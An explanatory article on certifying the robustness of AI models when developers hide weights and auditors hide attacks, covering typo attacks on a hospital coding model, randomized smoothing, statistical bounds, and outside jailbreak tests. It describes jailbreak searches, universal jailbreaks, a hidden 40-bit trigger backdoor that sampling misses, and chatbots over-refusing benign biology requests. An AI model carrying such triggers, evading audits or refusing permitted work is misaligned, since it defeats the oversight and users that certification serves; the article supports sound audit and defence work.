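# Certifying AI robustness without disclosing the model or the attacks

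## What is being certified, and what must stay secret?

In robustness certification, an outside body checks that a machine-learning model keeps working correctly when someone is trying to make it fail, and vouches for the result. The check concerns adversarial inputs, which are crafted to make a model fail, such as a slightly altered image or a prompt that gets round a refusal. Certification is harder when the outside body can't see everything, as is usually the case with commercial models. The company that built the model wants to keep its defences private, along with its weights (the learned numbers that determine what the model does). The outside body wants to keep its attacks private too, because a company that has seen them can patch those specific attacks without fixing the underlying weakness.

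The developer holds the model, the auditor checks it, and the relying party, such as a regulator or a hospital choosing software, acts on the result. The relying party normally sees neither the model nor the tests. It receives only a certificate, a signed statement from the auditor that a named model meets a stated robustness claim, with the scope of the claim and the evidence for it.

The kind of claim an auditor can make depends heavily on the model. An auditor can make an exact mathematical claim about a hospital classifier that must not change its answer when somebody misspells a word, but only a much looser claim about a chatbot that must keep refusing dangerous requests under attack.

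### The hospital classifier

After a patient goes home, hospital staff read the discharge summary and assign standard disease and procedure codes to it, which takes 25 to 43 minutes per patient on average. Raja and Tuwani (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems for ICD-9 Code Assignment*, attacked a neural network that does this job by adding typos to the summaries, such as "sespis" for "sepsis". For each summary, they found the word to which the network's error was most sensitive, generated its possible typos (an inserted, dropped or swapped letter, or a neighbouring key), kept the most damaging one, and moved on to another word. With 30 such typos in summaries of about 1,400 words, the share of correct codes among the network's top five fell from 0.62 to 0.377. When they picked the 30 words at random instead, it fell only to 0.567.

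That gap is why ordinary spelling tests aren't enough to show that a model is robust to attack. *Improving Postpolypectomy Surveillance Decisions Using an Automated Analysis* (Zecevic, De Martino and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that extracts findings from colonoscopy and pathology reports. The tool's scores fell only modestly with one to five simulated typos per report. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) evaluates three language models on health texts with typos, sound-alike words and missing words. Performance held steady or improved in 151 of 270 conditions. These results are encouraging for accidental errors, but neither team searched for the typo that would do the most harm, and a single one can be enough. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra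 and Lipton, 2019), one well-chosen character edit per text cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%.

The property that rules out such typos is local robustness: the model's decision stays the same for every input within a stated distance of one given input. For a classifier f, a given input x₀ and a distance ε:

f(x) = f(x₀) for every x with d(x, x₀) ≤ ε

For images, d is often the largest change to any single pixel. For text, a natural choice is the Levenshtein distance, the number of character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into the other. The typo "sespis" that Raja and Tuwani found is two edits away from "sepsis", so a guarantee at ε = 1 would not cover it.

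A claim about *every* x can be established by checking each one or by proving a bound. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) tries both. A single news text in its data can have up to 85,686 variants at one edit, and checking them all took roughly 15 to 30 seconds per text, depending on the model. At two edits there were too many variants for brute force to be practical. The alternative is a robustness bound, a guarantee of local robustness that is derived mathematically rather than by testing. The bound uses G, a number computed from the model's weights, which is the most that one edit can change the margin (the score of the model's chosen class minus the score of a rival class). If the margin on some text is 2.5 and G is 1, two edits can reduce it to 0.5 at worst, so the answer stays the same and there is no need to check the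 variants.

Such bounds are pessimistic. On news texts, the most accurate model tested was right 74.8% of the time. With one edit allowed, the best attack lowered its accuracy to 62.2%, and brute force confirmed that 62.07% of the answers were both right and robust, but the bound could prove only 38.8%. With two edits, accuracy under attack was 46.47% and the bound proved 13.93%, so the true figure lies between them. Readers of a certificate need to know whether its figure is an upper limit on robustness, found by an attack, or a lower limit, proved by a bound.

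Song, Luan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* that finding the exact worst case is NP-hard for a common type of network. Practical verifiers therefore compute a pessimistic estimate, a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is above zero, the model is robust at that input. Otherwise, the verdict is "unknown", because the model may still be robust.

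Local robustness concerns one input at a time, so a certificate can cover only a sample of discharge summaries unless someone recomputes the bound for each new patient. A robust model can also be useless. In one experiment, Abad Rocamora and colleagues pushed G so low during training that the model gave nearly the same answer to everything. It was right on 56.2% of film-review sentences and provably robust on 55.7%, an excellent ratio, but it was worthless as a classifier. Their method also doesn't cover transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, so it couldn't certify the colonoscopy tool of Zecevic and colleagues, which uses a 14-billion-parameter language model.

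### The chatbot

A chatbot's safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitors that keep it from giving harmful help. A jailbreak is a prompt or series of prompts that gets it to do what the safeguards should prevent. The formula above doesn't work for jailbreaks, because the attacker doesn't have to start from a given text and stay close to it. The attacker can write ten pages of fiction, switch languages, or spread the request over twenty messages, and there is no agreed measure of distance that puts all of these within ε of a given text. Somebody also has to judge whether an answer gave real help and so counts as a failure.

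So claims about safeguards use other measures. One is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in a defined test that make the model fail. Another is attacker effort, such as the hours or queries a skilled person needed before the first success. Both depend on the attacker as much as the model, and the first also depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. If a jailbreak works once in a hundred tries and the tries are independent, an attacker who makes a hundred tries has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so a 1% attack success rate can mean that a patient attacker usually succeeds.

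Both units also come from attacking, which yields only a ceiling. For the chatbot there is no floor to set beside it.

### What each side hides

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) calls the standoff a mutual privacy problem. Each party has things it wants to keep private and things it needs from the other. A privacy problem exists when one side needs something the other wants to hide, and it is mutual when this happens in both directions at once.

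Developers want to protect the weights above all, because the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train and a copy is as good as the original. Architecture and training methods are trade secrets. Training data may be expensive, personal, or a liability in a copyright suit. Details of the filters are sensitive because a leaked description of a safeguard helps people get round it. Bucknall and colleagues add the exact version of the model, which developers would be slower to admit they want to hide. A developer may benefit from submitting one version for audit and selling another, and being vague about versions keeps that option open.

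The auditor's list of secrets is shorter and gets less attention. It contains unreleased prompts, attack techniques, and the scoring method. If test questions end up in the training data, the next score measures memorisation. If the developer knows the scoring method, it can improve the score without improving the model. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software recognised the official test from signals such as steering wheel position and speed, and changed how the emission controls worked when no test was under way. An AI developer wouldn't need detection software, because it usually knows when the test is taking place and operates the machine it runs on.

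In the hospital case, another reason to keep the tests secret is that they are patient records. Song and colleagues start from the same situation, where a model owner won't show the weights and a data owner can't show the data.

The developer wants assurance that the auditor follows the agreed rules and handles secrets safely. It rarely needs to read the auditor's prompts for any other reason, but watching the auditor is the easiest way to get that assurance, and doing so exposes the tests. Some developers offer not to store what certain customers send, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an auditor could verify such a promise. Because of the risk of exposure, the makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark kept their fully private test set away from company-hosted models and used a "semi-private" set that they accepted might leak.

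There is a decent argument for telling the developer how the auditor tests its model. After an audit by the evaluation group now called METR, staff at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote that they could have helped it find more if they had known its methods. Bucknall and colleagues answer that a developer can give most of that help without seeing the tests, by providing deeper access and better information. This seems right for attack tests. An auditor can also hand over its attacks after the verdict, which helps the developer make repairs but means the auditor can't rely on those attacks in the next audit.

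### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access an auditor can have to the items on the developer's list. Black-box access lets the auditor send inputs and see outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word or the responses of its safety filters. White-box access lets the auditor examine everything, including the gradients that Raja and Tuwani used to choose their words.

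Charnock and colleagues track depth of access, information about the model (from a bare list of safeguards up to filter thresholds and internal test reports), and time. They combine depth and information into three levels, AL1 (black-box, minimal information), AL2 (grey-box, substantial) and AL3 (white-box, comprehensive), with at least 20 business days for the first two and more for the third. In practice, outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only about a week, and as of January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. More of one factor doesn't make up for a lack of another. For example, a hidden backdoor is very hard to find with black-box access, even with the full training data.

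This scheme was designed for testing dangerous capabilities, where the tester wants the safeguards switched off to see the worst the model can do. A robustness auditor needs them on, exactly as users meet them, and wants the unguarded version mainly as a baseline. Each deeper level of access also discloses more about the developer's model. The probabilities it assigns to words can, on their own, reveal details of its architecture.

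### Commitments

After an audit, a developer may claim that the model on the market is the one the auditor tested. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary ID that reveals nothing about it. This helps, but a developer can put the same ID on two different files. A commitment prevents this because it is a short cryptographic value tied to one file, such as the weights, without revealing the file.

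The usual ingredient is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. The standard function SHA-256 turns "hello" into a 64-character string that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. If a developer publishes the hash of its weights on Monday and presents different weights as the same ones on Friday, anyone who can check the file against the hash can detect the change.

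A plain hash protects a huge private file well enough, but not anything guessable. If an auditor publishes the hash of an attack prompt that came from a public collection, the developer can hash the whole collection and look for a match. To prevent this, the auditor can attach a long random string to the prompt before hashing and keep that string secret until it is time to reveal both. If auditors publish this commitment before the audit, they can also prove later that they didn't choose the tests after seeing the results.

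What a commitment can't do is show that the file is any good, or that the server answering users is running it.

### What a certificate has to contain

Certifying a model only as "robust" is useless, because robustness depends on the perturbation distance, the attacker and the model version. A useful certificate needs six parts. The example entries below are invented.

| Part | Hospital classifier | Chatbot |
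|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | On 80% of 1,000 sampled summaries the answer is right and no one-character edit changes it | Fewer than 1 in 100 attempts in the test got harmful help on the listed topics |
| Exact model | Commitment to the weights and the text-cleaning code | Commitment to the weights, filters, standing instructions and sampling settings |
| Attacker assumed | Knows the weights, can edit one character | Skilled, ordinary chat access, 40 hours |
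| Evidence | A robustness bound for each summary | Records of all attempts and the rule for judging success |
| Confidence | Certain for the sample, statistical for future patients | Limited to attacks like those in the test |
| Expiry | Any change to the model or the cleaning code | Any change to the system, or six months |

A certificate should state its confidence level separately, even when the evidence is mathematical. The guarantee in *RS-Del* (2023), which relies on random deletions from the input, holds with probability 1 − α, where α is the accepted chance of error. For whole companies, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines four assurance levels that tie confidence to access and time. The lowest involves a few weeks of work using an ordinary interface and a little private information. The highest requires continuous verification designed to catch active deception. A certificate should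 also give an expiry date because models change quickly. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change substantially even during a 20-day evaluation before release.

Any method for producing such a certificate under secrecy has to meet four demands.

1. A developer whose model does not meet the claim cannot get the certificate, except with negligible probability. Cryptographers call this soundness.
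2. The auditor and the relying party learn nothing about the model beyond the result.
3. The developer does not learn the tests.
4. The result applies to the model that people actually use.

Today, the auditor usually sends prompts to a model on the developer's own servers. This meets the second demand reasonably well and the third and fourth badly. It is doubtful that it can meet the first, since black-box access may not be enough. Giving the auditor the weights keeps the tests secret but exposes the model. A neutral intermediary who sees both sides' secrets could in theory satisfy everyone, but both sides would have to trust it, and the developer would have to give up some control. Zero-knowledge proofs show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data, but the auditing schemes of this kind that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed let the developer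 see the whole audit. They also discuss a trial with enclaves, which are hardware-isolated parts of a computer whose memory the machine's owner can't read. The trial came closer to hiding both sides' secrets, but it still showed the auditor the model's architecture and ran only benchmark questions.

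## What can an auditor conclude from queries alone?

In the simplest audit, the auditor sends inputs to the model, reads the outputs and counts the failures, while the weights stay with the developer. This requires no cryptography or special hardware.

An audit like this is much better at disproving a robustness claim than at proving one. Suppose the developer of the hospital classifier claims that no one-character edit changes the codes for a particular discharge summary. An auditor can disprove this by finding one typo that changes them, and anyone with access can repeat the query. If ten thousand typos change nothing, the claim is still unproven, because the next one might change the codes. Queries alone can prove a claim only when the set of inputs is small enough to try in full, as Abad Rocamora and colleagues did with one-edit variants of news texts. A 1,400-word summary has roughly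 450,000 such variants, counting only lower-case letters and spaces, so an auditor with a large query budget could prove the developer's claim without seeing the weights. An auditor could not try every possible input to a chatbot.

Attacks can also fail because of bugs in the attack code. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran an automated jailbreak search against a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, behind a filter that rejects odd-looking text. The search succeeded on 88.0% of 50 harmful requests, averaged over three runs. They then let the search split text into tokens (the words and word fragments a language model processes) without checking that the model would split it the same way. A single extra space can cause a mismatch. Success fell to 9.3%, although the model and the filter hadn't changed, so an auditor whose search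 had this bug would have mistakenly reported a strong defence.

### What a clean test proves

A claim about a failure rate is easier to support than a claim about every input. Suppose an auditor draws n prompts independently from a fixed distribution, such as a large pool of jailbreak attempts, and the chatbot fails on none of them. If its true failure rate on that distribution were p, the chance of such a clean test would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p for which this chance is still 5% is:

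p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of 3,000 prompts causes a failure, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%, meaning that the procedure gives too low a bound in at most one audit in twenty. For n prompts without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n. If there are some failures, the standard tool is the Clopper-Pearson method, which extends the calculation to any number of failures. Three failures in 3,000 give a bound of about 0.26%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided version that splits the permitted error between an upper and a lower bound. With that version, 3,000 prompts without a failure give 0.12%, so a certificate should specify which version the auditor used.

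At a failure rate of 0.1%, an attacker who sends 10,000 prompts from the same distribution can expect about ten successes, and sending that many is easy to automate. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take 3 million prompts without a failure.

These figures hold only if the prompts are independent. If the 3,000 prompts are 30 attacks with 100 rewordings each, the evidence may be closer to 30 tests, and 30 tests without a failure only bound the failure rate at 9.5%. The auditor also has to fix the number of prompts in advance or use a method designed for stopping early. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proposes one such method, confidence sequences, whose bounds remain valid when the auditor checks the results as they come in.

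Testing several versions of a model causes a similar problem, because a bad version can pass by luck. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) addresses this for guardrails, which are models that screen the requests sent to another model. It tests many candidate instructions for a guardrail, bounds the share of attacks that each one misses, and divides the permitted error among all the candidates. The same correction applies if a developer submits 20 versions of a chatbot and plans to release whichever passes. Each version then has a permitted error of 0.25% instead of 5%, and needs about 6,000 clean prompts to support the same 0.1% claim.

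The biggest limitation is that a certificate holds only for the distribution it was computed on. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) derives a certificate for a model that judges whether another model's answers are safe. That certificate holds only while the answering model's weights, its sampling procedure, its standing instructions and the distribution of prompts stay the same. A change to any of these requires computing it again.

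*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) shows how badly test results can fail to carry over to new questions, even without attacks. The experiment set confidence thresholds on one set of questions, aiming to keep the rate of wrong answers at or below 20%, and then applied them to another set. All five models exceeded that limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Nobody had picked the new questions to make the models fail. An attacker does pick prompts for that purpose, and a clean test on the auditor's prompts gives no bound on the error rate for prompts chosen that way.

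### A weakness that sampling can't find

Suppose a chatbot drops its safeguards whenever the prompt contains one particular string of ten characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f. Each character has 16 options, or 4 bits, so the string is a 40-bit secret with 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possible values.

An auditor who suspects this design could put a random string into each of 3,000 prompts, and would have about one chance in 370 million of hitting the right one. Even at a thousand different strings per second, the auditor would need 17 years to reach an even chance of finding it, whereas someone who already knows the string needs only one prompt.

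The auditor's certificate would still be correct, because the failure rate on prompts with random strings is about one in a trillion, far below 0.1%. But the certificate would not protect against the person who has the string.

A dishonest developer could plant a trigger like this, but similar weaknesses also arise by accident. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) notes that searches using a model's internals tend to find attacks that look like gibberish to people, and that human testers and black-box searches would be very unlikely to find them. It adds that a finite number of queries to a black box can't guarantee anything without additional assumptions.

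### A real bound from noisy queries

Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by changing the model. The new model runs the original on many randomly disturbed copies of the input and returns the most common answer. A tiny, carefully placed change to the input then has much less influence on the answer, and the auditor can calculate how much less.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the standard result for images. The method takes any classifier f and adds Gaussian noise to its input, shifting every pixel by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give under this noise. An auditor can certify g at an image x in four steps.

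1. Run f on a small number of noisy copies of x (Cohen and colleagues used 100) and note the most common class, A.
2. Run f on a large number of fresh noisy copies and count how many get class A.
3. Use Clopper-Pearson to turn the count into a lower bound p on the true probability of class A under noise.
4. If p is above one half, certify the radius R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p). If it isn't, abstain.

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function; for example, Φ⁻¹(0.975) is 1.96. The theorem guarantees that g returns class A for every image closer to x than R, where distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

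The proof considers the worst classifier that fits the evidence. Moving from x to an altered image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount, and the two clouds overlap. The auditor knows only that f gives class A on at least a share p of the first cloud. In the worst case, every wrong answer lies on the side towards which the cloud moves. Even then, after a shift of length d, class A keeps a share of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than R. The proof does not depend on how f works inside, so queries are enough.

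The table gives examples with σ = 0.25 and an error level of 0.001, meaning at most a one in a thousand chance that the certified radius is wrong. When all n copies agree, the lower bound is 0.001^(1/n).

| Noisy copies | Copies that got class A | Lower bound p | Certified radius R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 990 | 0.976 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 |

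With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.62 covers a change of about 5 brightness levels out of 255 in each of 1,000 pixels. Even in the best case, where every copy agrees, making a hundred times as many queries extends the radius by only about half. The error level applies to each image separately, so in a batch of 1,000 certified images one could easily be wrong.

On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images as correctly classified and robust at radius 0.5, and 12% at radius 3.0. Certifying one image took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds on one graphics card.

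The guarantee applies only to g, so the developer has to deploy g. If users get f, which answers once on the clean image, the certificate doesn't cover the model they use, even though every query in the audit went to f. Deploying f is an easy and tempting mistake because g is slower and less accurate. Cohen and colleagues found that 100 copies were enough for ordinary predictions, which took 0.15 seconds per image. But with so few copies the smoothed model abstained on 12% of images, and they warn that an attacker can make it abstain much more often with changes slightly smaller than the certified radius. In a hospital, each abstention would mean more work for the staff.

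Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Accurate*, measured the accuracy lost to smoothing and tried to avoid it. On ImageNet, their unsmoothed model classified 83.4% of images correctly and their smoothed one 57.2%. They built a combined system that sends only the inputs predicted to be certifiable to the smoothed model and the rest to an ordinary one. It classified 80.0% of images correctly, and 28.2% were both correct and certified at radius 1.0. Inputs that go to the ordinary model get no guarantee, and here fewer than half of the images went certifiably to the smoothed one. A certificate for a combined system should state that share.

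With smoothing, the auditor has no attack techniques to hide, because the bound covers every attack within the radius, including ones nobody has invented. The auditor still has to keep secret the images it will certify, like any other test set. It should also draw the noise itself, because a developer could rig the noise.

### Noise for words

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that Gaussian noise on tokens isn't well defined, because language models work on a fixed vocabulary. Adding 0.25 to a word, for example, has no meaning. Text needs another kind of disturbance, such as the random deletions in *RS-Del*, or masking, which replaces random tokens with a blank.

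Chen and colleagues derive the bound for masking. Suppose the noise blanks out each token with probability β, and an attacker has replaced d tokens. With probability β^d the noise blanks out all d of them, removing the attack. The attack can therefore lower the probability of the right answer by at most 1 − β^d.

Suppose a classifier gives the right answer on 99% of masked copies and needs to stay above 50%. If the noise masks half of the text, replacing a single token could lower the 99% to 49%, so the certificate doesn't cover even one replacement. Masking nine tokens in ten extends the certificate to six replacements, but the classifier then has to reach 99% with only a tenth of the words visible. A hospital could try this for its coding system, which chooses from a fixed list of codes, but it would have to accept that the system sees most of each discharge summary as blanks.

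A chatbot's free-text answers are rarely identical, so there is no majority to take. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) solves this for models that accept pictures as well as text by having a judge label each response harmful or harmless and then smoothing the labels. Smoothing usually takes tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples for each input, which is impractical when every sample is a whole generated answer, so the paper also studies how much the certified radius shrinks with fewer samples. Chen and colleagues describe a similar construction for text but expect practical certificates to remain difficult. They instead certified a safety detector, a classifier that decides whether a request is harmful. With GPT-4o as the detector and noise that swaps tokens at random, the guarantee covered 2.02 replaced tokens on average.

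Two tokens is very little compared with a real jailbreak, but a larger radius would allow changes to the request's meaning. Chen and colleagues note that 20 added tokens are enough to do this, for example by asking the model to refuse and explain the danger. A detector that still called this request harmful would be wrong. Local robustness is a sensible goal only when every input within the radius deserves the same answer, and for text this holds only for changes of up to a handful of words.

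SmoothLLM, an early certified defence against jailbreaks, runs the model on several randomly altered copies of a prompt and combines the responses. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once k of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds. In tests with two known attack methods, the success rate declined gradually as more characters changed. The paper instead assumes only that the attack fails with at least a given probability, and estimates the values from such tests. This is more realistic, but it makes the certificate depend on known attacks again, which a robustness bound is supposed to avoid.

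### Statistical certificates for language models

Most recent certificates for language models leave out the noise and return to sampling prompts. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for specifying exactly which prompts a certificate covers. In one example, a map links related harmful questions, and a random walk along the links produces a conversation. After many such conversations, the Clopper-Pearson method bounds the probability that the chatbot gives a harmful answer at some point in a conversation. This improves on an unexplained pool of prompts because the relying party can read the program and see what the auditor sampled. However, the random walk ignores the chatbot's last answer, which an attacker would use to choose the next question.

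The strongest results from queries alone are those showing that a model is not robust. Chaudhary and colleagues showed with 95% confidence that Qwen-3 (4B), a small open model, has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information on one adversarial distribution. *BEAVER* (2025) tested five models on another privacy distribution and found, also with 95% confidence, that at least 42% of the adversarial contexts were risky for each model. Failing on a quarter of one set of attacks is enough to show that a model is not robust, but a low failure rate on that set would not show that it resists other attacks.

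Nazeri and colleagues certify a single prompt. Language models choose each token partly at random, so a prompt that gets a refusal once may get a harmful answer the next time. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. In their example, a model gave no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0, with the same prompt and weights. Sampling that finds no harmful answers can't show that the probability of harm is above zero.

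Nazeri and colleagues therefore also search for harmful answers directly. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the probability of a complete answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Adding up the probabilities of the harmful answers found gives a lower bound on the total probability of a harmful answer, with no sampling error. Any search method is valid, since a poor one only weakens the bound. They guide their search with the model's internal signals, which a black-box auditor doesn't have.

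Conversations are harder to certify than single prompts. If a chatbot has at least a 95% chance of staying safe in any one turn, the guarantee falls to about 60% over ten turns (0.95¹⁰) and about 8% over fifty. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) slows this decline by grouping conversations into clusters and separately bounding the risk of staying in a cluster and the risk of moving between clusters. In one of the paper's worked examples, this raises the guarantee for twenty turns from 12% to 24%, which is still low.

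Liu and colleagues' formal guarantee also covers only an attacker who makes small character edits to given messages. They did test a Crescendo-style attack, which leads the conversation step by step towards a harmful request, and found that the models stayed safe more often than the bound required. This test result is reassuring, but they acknowledge that the bound doesn't cover this kind of attack.

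### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that query access alone is not enough for a rigorous audit. Google had taken the opposite view in 2021, when it told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify a system than access to its source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs.

Their argument starts from the premise, which is hard to dispute, that nobody can try every possible input. Auditors therefore choose inputs by rules of thumb, and tests chosen this way have repeatedly missed jailbreaks and backdoors. The 40-bit trigger is an extreme example of what such tests can miss.

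Casper and colleagues add that the choice of inputs skews the result. A model can pass simple tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased. Secret tests make it harder for a developer to patch only the tested cases, but they don't solve this problem.

Queries don't let the auditor examine the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses all 3,000 test prompts, the model itself may be robust, or a good filter may be protecting a fragile model. The two systems look the same from outside, but the second is much more vulnerable once someone finds a way around the filter.

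The central premise is that an auditor with access to the weights can mount stronger attacks than one limited to queries. The auditor can compute gradients, which show how each small change to an input affects the output. Casper and colleagues observe that many black-box attacks are indirect versions of white-box ones, and that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found by running a white-box search on an open model, then reused. The auditor can also disturb the model's internal signals directly. If the model withstands this, the auditor has some assurance about untested inputs. Briefly retraining the model on a few harmful examples can also bring out abilities that its safeguards hide but don't remove.

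The evidence that gradients help an attack is strong for images but more mixed for text. When Chen and colleagues added gradients to their jailbreak search, its success rate fell from 88.0% to 42.7%. Running the search against the whole defended system mattered most. When it optimized against the bare model and ignored the filter, its success rate was only 8.0%. The test covered one small model with one filter, but it suggests that an auditor of a chatbot might gain more from detailed information about the safeguards than from the weights.

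The last premise is that looking inside a model can provide evidence that a failure is absent, while queries can't. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may be telling users what they want to hear. If nobody can work out a user's politics from the model's internal signals, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to suit those politics. The logic is sound, but they concede that the methods are imperfect and that no one has yet thoroughly analyzed a large model.

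The argument shows that black-box audits miss things that other audits could find. It doesn't show that white-box audits can certify robustness, and Chaudhary and colleagues think they can't. They argue that white-box verification becomes too imprecise as models get larger and doesn't scale to modern language models, so statistical certificates from queries are the strongest guarantee available. The two positions are compatible. Access to the weights helps an auditor find failures, but most of the figures that anyone can currently prove about a large language model come from sampling, and they hold only for the distribution sampled.

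Developers object that deeper access could leak the model. Casper and colleagues reply that an auditor can get most of the benefits of white-box access without a copy of the weights. A developer could offer an interface through which the auditor runs its own analyses on the model while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The auditor could first develop the analyses with full access to a mock model, then submit them to run on the real one. For unrestricted access, auditors could work in a secure room on the developer's premises, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Confidentiality contracts and conflict-of-interest rules, which already apply to financial auditors, would cover what the auditors remember after they leave.

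This is a good reply to the objection, although Casper and colleagues admit that nobody has yet worked out how to make such an interface both flexible and secure. Some seemingly harmless outputs, such as the products of weights and internal signals, could let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Both arrangements also protect only the developer, who could record every analysis the auditor runs through the interface or in the secure room.

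## What do outside attack tests on today's language models show?

Outside experts who attack a commercial chatbot's safeguards usually get past them. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has found a jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it has tested, according to its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The systems differ mainly in how long it takes to find one.

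In attack tests, the testers choose each prompt based on the last answer, as a real attacker would. Most statistical certificates rely on random sampling from a fixed distribution. The testers' attempts don't come from one, so the statistical bounds for clean tests don't apply to them.

### How a safeguard test works

The testers start from a list of harmful requests that the developer's rules forbid. Sometimes the developer supplies this list. When UK AISI attacked the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it used malicious queries that OpenAI had provided, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Using the developer's list avoids arguments about what counts as a failure, but the developer then knows which requests to defend against.

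The rules on what a model may do also differ between models. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, the same safeguards as its earlier Claude Fable 5, except that Opus 5 may look for vulnerabilities in source code. An answer that identifies such vulnerabilities could therefore count as a jailbreak of Fable 5 but be permitted for Opus 5. Attack success rates for two models are comparable only if the lists of forbidden requests match.

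Testers usually look for a universal jailbreak, which works on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. OpenAI expects that someone trying to build a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so a jailbreak that works on only one question would be much less useful to them than a universal one.

Outside teams often get more access than ordinary users. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025) describes how OpenAI gave UK AISI non-public tools and design details, and set up special configurations for its tests. Four private firms that attacked GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, used a testing interface that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt. This feedback let them look for weak points one stage at a time, which ordinary queries don't allow.

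A model's compliance doesn't prove that an attack has succeeded. Some attacks also damage the model's reasoning, so a jailbroken model may comply but give bad advice. UK AISI warns that compliance rates don't capture whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could obtain it. It therefore compares the jailbroken model's accuracy with that of a similarly capable model without safeguards. In its tests, universal jailbreaks made the safeguarded model nearly as accurate as the one without safeguards, so the safeguards gave almost no protection once the attack was known.

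OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model, explains how the company grades the severity of a jailbreak. OpenAI first checks how much forbidden help the jailbreak makes available, then how much of the model's ability remains. For cyber attacks, it measures remaining ability with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Astra gets a full score in ordinary capability tests, so a jailbreak that damages its abilities should lower its score.

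Some safeguards make grading even harder. When Anthropic's filters detect a cyber request to Claude Fable 5, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. A tester who counts only refusals as failed attacks could mistake Opus 4.8's answer for a successful attack on Fable 5.

A good test also includes harmless requests, since a chatbot that refuses everything would pass any jailbreak test. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards on allowed 95.3% of benign biology requests, down from 99% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also refused more harmful requests, but some of that improvement may come from refusing more biology requests overall.

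### Ten minutes or seven hours

UK AISI measured attacker effort in tests of two leading systems released six months apart. In each test, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. Finding one took 10 minutes on the first system and more than 7 hours on the second, about 40 times as long. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

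Safeguards have clearly improved, but the figure of 40 deserves little weight because it depends partly on which attacks others had already published. In the first test, the expert found and applied a public attack, while in the second, the expert had to develop a new one. If nobody had published the first attack, that test might have taken far longer than 10 minutes. Anyone who obtained the second attack could probably repeat it in much less than 7 hours.

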